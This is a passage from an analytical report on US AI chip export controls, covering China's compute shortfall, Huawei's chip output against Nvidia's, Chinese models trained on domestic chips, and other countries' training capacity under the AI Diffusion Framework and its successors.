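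If all 879,000 chips had arrived, they would have added about 30 per cent to the computing in ChinaTalk's count, but very few did. By May, about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them.

US export licences are better evidence of American policy than of how much computing power China has. A licence permits a sale, but the buyer must still want the chip at the price offered, and the Chinese government must allow the import. China's earlier restrictions on the H20 suggest that it doesn't automatically accept every chip the US agrees to sell.

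### What would China have bought without the controls?

Companies had applied to sell China 3.4 million chips in those six months, more than ChinaTalk's entire count. This suggests very strong demand, but Chinese companies would probably have paid for fewer. At roughly $25,000 each, the price of an H200, the chips would have cost $85 billion, more than eight times the yearly AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies. Buyers who expect officials to approve only part of an order also have a reason to request more than they want.

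China's earlier share of the market gives another estimate of the shortfall. Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and the other countries affected by the new rules had recently provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. With a similar share of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, China would have had 4 to 5 million. The table compares this with the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's count and converts the shortfall into time using the catch-up formula.

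| China's share without controls | H100-equivalents | Shortfall | Delay if methods improve threefold a year | Delay if they improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 3 million | 7 per cent | under 1 month | under 1 month |
| 20 per cent | 4 million | 30 per cent | 4 months | 2 months |
| 25 per cent | 5 million | 44 per cent | 6 months | 3 months |

A share of 25 per cent seems too high. Google and Amazon keep most of the chips they design for their own data centres, so China's share of all computing would have been lower than its share of Nvidia's sales. American companies have also greatly increased their spending since 2023, and Chinese companies might not have kept up even in an open market. But the table counts a smuggled or rented chip the same as one that a company owns and can place where it likes. The controls have therefore probably hurt China more than the shortfall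 in the table suggests.

The controls may also have helped American companies directly. Advanced chips have been scarce for most of this period, so many of the chips China could not buy went to other customers, mostly in the United States. The January rule reflects this by requiring exporters to show that sales to China won't delay American orders.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. A shortage that mainly limits experiments won't show up in the size of a company's released models.

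Reactions to the November rule were gloomier. In AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, called the rule and American companies' measures against distillation a short-term "total lockdown". But the founder of an education company told AFP that the rule had hardly affected businesses that build products on existing models, since few of them train their own.

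### Do the leaks matter more than the substitution?

Supporters of the controls accept that some chips still get through, and want to tighten them. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, argued in Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) that the controls buy time, but that chips can too easily be moved through third countries. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, objected to selling China H200 chips, arguing that total computing power matters more than the quality of each chip, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He had earlier proposed letting China buy only chips slightly better than those it can make in quantity. This limit would rise as Chinese chips improved, so American companies would keep some sales.

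Tracking the chips is one way to reduce the leaks. Nvidia offers customers optional software that can show which country a chip is in. It opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory. Congress may add the bill to the annual defence bill this month. Location checks would help against smuggling but not against renting, because a rented chip stays in the country to which Nvidia sold it.

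Opponents argue that the controls cost American companies sales and push China to make its own chips. Nvidia put the cost of the April 2025 halt in H20 sales to China at $5.5 billion. Much of that was for chips it had already made or ordered and could not easily sell to anyone else, so the loss came as much from the sudden change of policy as from the policy itself. A refused H200 sale costs Nvidia less while other customers are waiting for the chips, but it will cost a good deal more if the shortage ends.

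It is harder to tell whether selling American chips to China would slow its own chipmaking. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in 2025 that if China wasn't buying American chips, it was making its own and might jump ahead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replies that Chinese chipmakers can't produce enough to meet demand, and that Beijing will reserve customers for them whatever the United States sells. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also uses this production limit to argue for keeping the controls. China's restrictions on the H20 support the claim that Beijing will reserve customers for its own chipmakers. But AFP reports that Chinese laboratories mostly preferred Nvidia chips for training until recently, so the government had not made all of them switch.

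Chinese laboratories now have less choice of chips. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors in November that they expected Chinese laboratories to rely more on domestic chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips of its own design, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. If Chinese factories can already sell every chip they make, new customers won't increase output at once, but they do bring money for expansion. Once the laboratories have rewritten their training software for Chinese chips, they also have less reason to return to Nvidia if the United States changes its policy again.

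## Can China replace the chips it cannot buy?

Chinese laboratories can switch to Chinese chips only as fast as Chinese companies can make them. Huawei, the largest of these companies, will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year, but Nvidia's chips will provide about 26 times as much computing power. The controls on American chips bring Huawei customers, but other controls restrict its access to the machines, factories and memory it needs to make chips for those customers.

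### From a silicon wafer to an AI chip

A factory called a foundry prints a chip's design onto silicon discs, or wafers, and cuts them into rectangular pieces called dies. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking thin memory dies and wiring them together vertically. In the last stage, packaging, a company mounts processor dies and HBM side by side on a base full of very fine wires.

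| Stage | Leading suppliers | Main Chinese suppliers | What the controls restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | None for advanced chips | The most advanced machines |
| Processor dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC | Making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC | Sales to China, and some equipment |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu | Relatively little |

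A lithography machine prints the design by projecting a pattern of light onto a coated wafer. The narrowest lines it can print in one exposure are about

0.25 × λ / NA

wide, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With an NA of 1.35, they can print lines about 36 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and reach about 10 nanometres with an NA of 0.33. The Dutch government has never let ASML, their only maker, ship one to China.

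A foundry can print finer lines with a DUV machine by using multipatterning. It prints and etches part of the pattern, then adds more lines in the gaps. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, says it has reached 12 nanometres by dividing the spacing in four, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). But each round takes more machine time, and a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin the chip. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, point out that an older ASML machine that China could still buy can make chips of the 7-nanometre class, and probably denser ones if someone will pay for the slow output and the waste. (These class names are labels for generations of technology and don't measure any part of the chip.)

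SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to this year. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at about half of TSMC's density until 2030 and doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

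Multipatterning also makes defects more common, and large dies suffer most from them. If defects occur at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, the share of dies that work, called the yield, is

e^(−D × A),

where A is the die's area in square millimetres. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of these work, D is about 0.0026, and only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei has probably changed its designs for this reason. Its Ascend 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the same defect rate, the smaller dies would have a yield of 35 per cent instead of 18. Real yields can be higher, because designers can switch off faulty parts of a die. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres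 was below 50 per cent in 2025, against 90 per cent for TSMC.

### Stockpiles from Taiwan and South Korea

Huawei's recent output has depended heavily on foreign parts. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei through other companies, though TSMC says it followed the rules. Patel and colleagues think Huawei would have made far fewer chips in 2024 and 2025 without these dies.

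China also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and gave sellers until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in that time, and Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million in all. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of them this year.

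### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production from the memory available for each type of chip. The table shows those estimates multiplied by each chip's rated speed.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
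| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |

This comes to 1.5 million chips, or about 860,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's own total is 880,000. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power.

Nvidia produces about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei because it makes about 3.9 times as many chips and its average chip is 6.6 times as fast. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100s per chip, while the average Huawei chip is equivalent to 0.59 of an H100.

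The estimate for Huawei seems reasonable. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* says that the research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of the year. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would make only 6 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. This comparison leaves out other Chinese companies. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei. But the comparison also leaves out the American chips that Google and Amazon design.

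Huawei comes closer to Nvidia on memory speed, which matters more when a model answers questions than when it is being trained. The 950DT reads its memory half as fast as Nvidia's B300 but does less than a sixth as many calculations a second. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which would make them equal in memory speed per dollar. But the memory shortage has since pushed the 950DT's price above $37,000, according to Reuters figures cited by Inc. Russia, so it no longer matches the B300 on that measure.

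Patel and colleagues had expected much lower production in 2026. They thought CXMT would make enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and that Huawei would not reach a million without more foreign memory. They were about right on CXMT, but they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and it now appears to be in half of Huawei's chips. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HBM, but Epoch AI infers from the memory's speed, and from a picture said to show the chip, that it is closer to the kind used in phones. The 950PR is meant for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory speed.

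### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

Without foreign HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. It assumes that CXMT will expand its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. The main cause of the gap then changes:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
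|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

More memory alone would not bring Huawei close to Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would still make only 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. In its optimistic case for 2030, China makes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The 2030 estimate is rough because Huawei has not yet designed the chips.

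The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 by a simpler method. It assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, well above most estimates at the time. It found that Huawei's output of computing power would still fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's chips were improving quickly.

The newest reports on Chinese memory are better for Huawei, but they conflict. In October, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E, a fairly recent type of HBM, was usable, against about 70 per cent at the market leader, SK Hynix. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that in tests the memory performed more like the previous generation. Freedom Bunker's *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley report that CXMT began mass production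 in November with a yield, or usable share, of about 40 per cent. But Tom's Hardware wrote in late November that CXMT was reportedly making only early trial batches and that no Chinese company could yet produce HBM in volume. A yield of 40 per cent would be quick progress, but Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 already assumes that yields improve.

Huawei is also designing its own HBM. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, describes a version that Huawei will present at a conference in 2027. Its makers bond whole wafers instead of stacking separate dies. This allows very dense connections, but they can't discard bad dies before bonding. If 90 per cent of the dies on each of five wafers worked, only 59 per cent of the stacks would have no bad dies. Huawei hasn't named the company that makes its HBM.

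To prove the forecast wrong, Huawei would need both much better processors and more memory. A working Chinese EUV machine could eventually provide the processors, as could renewed access to TSMC. Better software would also get more performance out of the chips Huawei already makes.

### Linking more chips together

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack. Each 910C can do 754 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a CloudMatrix can do about 290,000 trillion. An Nvidia system with 72 B300 chips, at 2,500 trillion each, can do 180,000 trillion. The Chinese system is about 1.6 times as fast in theory. Cunningham estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems use about 23 megawatts, or 0.55 megawatts each, roughly four times as much as one Nvidia system. China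 has plenty of electricity, so it can supply the extra power more easily than most countries.

Larger systems suit many current models. These models divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few for each token, so a developer can spread the experts over many chips. Huawei planned to start shipping the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system with up to 8,192 chips, late this year. Its chips can't all exchange data at full speed, because messages between distant ones pass through several shared links. Its performance will depend on how well the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge this.

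Better links don't increase the supply of chips. Huawei's whole chip output for 2026 would fill about 180 SuperPoDs, leaving none for smaller customers.

### Larger packages and stacked processors

Huawei plans to quadruple the speed of its chips by 2028, when the Ascend 970 is due. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent. If density contributes a factor of 1.2, the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come mostly from putting more silicon into each package. Larger packages are harder to assemble, and a faulty one wastes more good parts. TSMC is also enlarging the packages it makes for Nvidia.

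In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. This shortens some wires and fits more transistors into the same area. Huawei used the method in a phone chip this year and reports a 54 per cent increase in transistor density. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process, although each layer will still use older, less efficient transistors.

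Export controls restrict chip stacking less than they restrict lithography. Chinese companies can still buy most of the machines that align and bond the layers, and they have decades of experience in packaging. But an AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, and assuming the bonding never failed, about half of the stacks made from two phone dies would work, but fewer than 2 per cent of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies would. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about ten for a phone chip. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser circuits made by TSMC.

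### Has anyone trained a leading model on Chinese chips?

Blablová and Rahman found that over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips. Huawei's programming software, CANN, was one reason. It is years younger than Nvidia's CUDA, and developers complained of crashes and poor documentation. Unnamed people told the Financial Times that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 and went back to Nvidia, although Huawei had sent engineers to help.

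Three Chinese companies have since provided better evidence, though they have often claimed less than the headlines suggested. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said only that it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had been used for some of the training, but Huawei did not specify which stage. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of its post-training, but finds no proof that they were used for pre-training.

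Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told analysts on 19 November that the next generation of Qwen was training on chips from T-Head. Neither Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* nor IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026) reports how many chips Alibaba is using or whether they are doing all of the training. Alibaba had released Qwen4-Max three days earlier, so he may have meant a later model. Alibaba plans to sell shares in T-Head, which gives it a reason to advertise the chips. The T-Head chip that Alibaba calls China's most powerful will not be in mass production until early 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026).

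The food-delivery company Meituan has given the most detail. *LongCat-2.0*, its description of the model it released in June, states that the full training run took place on "AI ASIC superpods" and covered more than 35 trillion tokens. Meituan said on WeChat that it used 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan did not name the manufacturer, but 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, mentions that Meituan's engineers worked on faults in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips.

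The chip model is less certain. Cunningham infers from the limited memory that Meituan used the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that others have inferred it was the 910C, which has 64 gigabytes for each of its two dies. If Meituan used the 910C and counted each die as a chip, it may have used only about 25,000 packages.

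Meituan's numbers fit together fairly well. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 910Bs would need about 33 days for this, allowing for faults and delays. Meituan reported a steady rate of more than a trillion tokens a day, which implies at most 35 days. Both calculations rely on Meituan's disclosures, so they show that the claim is plausible but don't independently confirm it.

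LongCat is still far from the frontier in training compute. Grok 4 used about 50 times as much, which would have taken Meituan's cluster four and a half years. Cunningham estimates that a run of that size would take nearly three years on 50,000 of Huawei's newer 950DTs and three or four months on 50,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. LongCat did well on some of Meituan's coding tests, but The Decoder reports that it trailed Gemini and GPT-5.5 on others, in some cases by a wide margin.

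Chinese companies can therefore probably train good models entirely on Chinese chips, but a run as large as the biggest American ones would take far more chips or far more time. Cunningham thinks a company could develop a model like Kimi K3 with 50,000 to 100,000 950-type chips, available for much of a year. Huawei will make enough chips for several such projects in 2026, but most of its customers also need them to serve users.

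### Did the controls speed up substitution?

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and identified hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan. Alibaba founded T-Head in 2018, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019. According to the research firm TechInsights, SMIC was shipping simple 7-nanometre chips by 2021. Some of this work was a response to earlier American restrictions, since the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020.

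But Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy the results. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Its share fell to 55 per cent in 2025, according to Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor*, and to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, when Huawei had 28 per cent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its share had fallen to zero, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. He was exaggerating, or the fall did not last, since IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

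Chinese companies mostly filled a gap that Nvidia left. IDC's growth figures imply that total shipments rose by only about 5 per cent over the year, during a worldwide AI boom. The Chinese government's own limits on Nvidia imports caused part of the shift.

Investment in Chinese chipmaking followed customer demand. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. A new round of the national fund, started in May 2024, put about $2 billion into CXMT. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* reports that third-quarter revenue at the chip designer MetaX was nearly five times that of a year earlier.

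The AI boom would have brought in some of this money anyway. CXMT made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because a worldwide shortage raised the price of ordinary memory. It can now pay for new HBM factories largely out of profits that have little to do with export controls.

The controls on chips help Huawei by keeping out Nvidia's best products, which gives it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But the controls on manufacturing limit how many chips it can make for them. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, has said that the company has no plans for large-scale exports because it can't meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, over three times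 as many chips as it is likely to make. The controls have therefore probably made China try harder to replace foreign chips while reducing the number it can produce this decade.

Software is the main exception, because improving it doesn't require lithography machines. Chinese laboratories that might have stayed with CUDA now have to find and fix the problems in CANN, and Huawei can use what they learn to design its next chips. In late November DeepSeek released an update to its software for running models, with improvements for the 950DT. Such work makes Ascend chips more useful, including those Huawei has already sold.

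## Can countries other than the United States and China train frontier models?

France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India have all trained language models from scratch. Their training runs with public figures used at most a few per cent of the computing used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known in mid-2026. Most of these countries lack the money for a larger run. The UAE has the money but needs American permission to buy chips. In January 2025 the United States adopted worldwide chip quotas to preserve this gap by law, but it never enforced them.

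### Four levels of ability

| Level | What a country needs | What foreigners can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Using foreign models | Internet access and a subscription | The model |
| Adapting open-weight models | A small skilled team and some chips | The next generation of models |
| Training its own models below the frontier | Experienced staff, thousands of chips and millions of dollars a run | New chips |
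| Training at the frontier | Hundreds of thousands of chips and tens of billions of dollars a year | New chips |

A country that only uses models run by foreign companies can suddenly lose access to them, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026 when an American order led the company to switch off its strongest models. A country that adapts open-weight models can keep using the ones it has downloaded. Training a model from scratch also gives a country's engineers practice at pre-training, which they will need if foreign companies stop publishing weights.

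Space policy has a similar scale. *Charting the Evolution of Satellite Programs in Developing Countries* (Wood and Weigel, 2012) charts the progress of eight countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America on a "space technology ladder". A country sets up a space agency, then operates a satellite in low orbit, then one in the high orbit used for communications, and finally launches satellites itself. Within each satellite stage, a country may first buy a satellite along with training, then build one in the seller's workshop, then build one at home with foreign help, and finally build one alone.

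South Korea and the UAE both learned to build satellites by working with more experienced foreign teams. Korean students built their country's first satellite at a British university in 1992. Some of them later founded a company that sold satellites to Dubai and trained Emirati engineers on the job. In 2018, the UAE launched a satellite that its own engineers had built at home.

The comparison between satellites and AI works best at the middle stages of capability. An engineer who helps build a satellite in the seller's workshop gains tacit knowledge, but a company that pays to use a foreign model learns almost nothing about training one. It learns more by adapting an open-weight model. The standard for the highest stage also keeps rising in AI, while it has changed little for satellites.

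### Four national programmes

France's main AI developer is Mistral, which a former Google DeepMind researcher and two former Meta researchers founded in 2023. It has several hundred employees. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, about a fifth of what Anthropic now spends on computing in three months. Most of the money came from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. The model ranked sixth among open-weight models on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Mistral clearly has the skill, and France can buy chips freely, so Mistral's limit is money. It has announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 newer chips, which would take about 14 months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

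South Korea is running a competition to develop models that reach 95 per cent of the performance of the best foreign ones. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to share support worth about 530 billion won ($380 million), and planned to eliminate teams until two remained. It dropped two in January 2026, including one from the internet company Naver, which had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen although the rules required teams to train their own.

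One of the remaining teams, from LG, trained K-EXAONE on 11 trillion tokens. The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token, so training took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 0.3 per cent of Grok 4's total. South Korea could train a much larger model. Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for government projects, and those 50,000 could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about five months. But the government has promised them to many users. South Korea is limited by money, and it worsens the shortage by dividing its funds among competing teams.

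The UAE was closer to the frontier in 2023 than it has been since. That September, a government institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then the largest open-weight model, which it had trained on 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. The run took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps a fifth of what GPT-4 had used. In September 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Qwen. The university then trained its own model, K2-V2, with about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The UAE's largest known training run had grown by only about 30% in two years, while frontier runs had grown about 25-fold. The country has plenty of money and electricity. The need for American permission to buy chips has limited it most, although it also depends heavily on foreign researchers.

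India approved a national AI programme in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, or about $1.25 billion, over five years. It offers companies and universities cheap access to about 38,000 chips. The start-up Sarvam received 4,096 H100s for six months. In May 2025 Sarvam released a model adapted from one of Mistral's, which disappointed Indians who had expected a home-grown one. In February 2026 it released two models that it had trained from scratch. India's main limit is money, followed by experience, since many of its best researchers work abroad.

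Larger private projects may help India. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a plan by Mukesh Ambani, the country's richest person, for a three-gigawatt data centre costing $20 billion to $30 billion. A fully equipped data centre typically costs $38 billion per gigawatt, so the estimate for Ambani's project must leave out most of the chips.

| Model | Operations used in training | Share of Grok 4's | Country's tightest limit |
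|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (South Korea) | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% | Money |
| K2-V2 (UAE) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1% | Permission to buy chips |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | 7 × 10²⁴ if the run took three months | 1.4% | Money |
| Sarvam's models (India) | Less than 2 × 10²⁵ | Under 4% | Money |

The Indian figure assumes that Sarvam's chips worked on nothing else for six months, so the real one is probably much lower. All these models date from the winter of 2025–26, and each country may have trained larger ones since. If methods improve tenfold a year, the catch-up formula implies that a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need about two years to match the leader's present results. Lack of published knowledge does not seem to be the main obstacle for any of the four.

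### The AI Diffusion Framework

Until January 2025 the United States mostly limited its chip controls to China and a few dozen other countries. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework sorted countries into three tiers and would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, with exemptions for some buyers.

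Tier one consisted of 18 allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which could go on buying without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes made up tier three and could buy almost nothing. Everyone else was in tier two, from Poland, Israel and India to Yemen. CSIS gives the limits for tier two in H100-equivalents:

| Buyer in a tier-two country | Limit |
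|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,699, outside the national cap |
| Whole country | 49,901 in total up to the end of 2027 |
| Company with special approval | About 100,000 in 2025, rising to 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 |

A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States. To get special approval, a company had to meet strict security standards and show that it was reducing its dependence on Chinese suppliers.

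American cloud companies could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States, at least three-quarters in tier-one countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one tier-two country. The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Winter-Levy (2025) notes in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* that no existing model met this threshold. Grok 4 exceeded it later that year.

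The aim was to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and a few trusted countries. CSIS describes the aim as keeping tier-two countries at least a generation behind the frontier. The national cap of about 50,000 H100s would not have done this alone at first, because that many chips in one building could perform 10²⁶ operations in eleven weeks. But by the end of 2025 this was only 3 per cent of what OpenAI was using, and the cap would not have risen for another two years.

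### Was it a good idea?

The best argument for the framework was that the United States was already making such decisions, slowly and one deal at a time. American officials had spent months negotiating over chips for G42, which eventually sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. Winter-Levy explains that officials wanted to replace these negotiations with standard terms. They also believed that the United States could insist on its terms because China had no AI chips to spare for export. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the House committee on China supported the approach.

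Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. They had sales to lose, and Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have broken the 7 per cent limit. But they also argued that buyers facing quotas would turn to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the rule sent 120 countries the message that they couldn't necessarily count on American companies for the AI they wanted (ABC News, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*).

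Allies objected to their ranking. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in tier one, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that this would have split the EU's internal market. CSIS warned that tier-two countries might respond by developing modest chips of their own or by building on Chinese open-weight models, which no chip quota could stop.

As chips improved, the caps allowed fewer of them but the same amount of computing. For example, 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. CSIS also complained that the caps were therefore shrinking, which is misleading. They shrank only compared with what the leaders were using, and that was their purpose.

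Events since then have supported the officials on chips. Huawei still can't meet demand at home, so it could not have replaced Nvidia in many countries. The officials were also right to worry about Malaysia, where CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity by 2027. The critics' worry about models looks better founded than their worry about chips, since K2 Think used Chinese weights in a country that had good relations with Washington and no quota in force. It is unknown whether tier-two countries would have formed a bloc, because the rule never applied to them.

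### From quotas to deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. The European Commission welcomed the decision. For the next year and a half the United States again negotiated with one country at a time, but now asked for investment in return. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, licences for Saudi Arabia and the UAE reportedly required the two countries to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home.

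A draft rule of February 2026 would have made this a general policy, with tiers based on cluster size instead of country. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received quick approval. A buyer who wanted 200,000 or more would have needed an agreement between governments and an investment in the United States. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March.

The November 2026 rule formally abolished the framework, including its control on model weights. The rule deals mainly with Chinese companies' use of rented chips, but it also settles what other countries need a licence for.

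| Destination | Is a licence needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Most countries, including France, South Korea, Japan and India | No, unless the data centre gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Yes, unless the buyer has an American parent |
| UAE | Yes, except for approved buyers |
| About 40 countries, including China, Russia and much of the Middle East and Central Asia | Yes |

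The figure of 40 comes from The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) and describes the position before the rule added the five countries in the second row. India and Poland have gained most from the change, because they would have faced a quota under the framework and now face none. Malaysia is no longer assured of any chips, though it can buy an unlimited number if Washington agrees.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes another restriction, which affects countries that want to design their own AI chips. A foundry such as TSMC now needs a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the designer is approved or authorised. Designers in some countries, notably Israel, cannot qualify as authorised, so the rule immediately disrupts the business of those not already approved.

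### Sharing, renting and hosting

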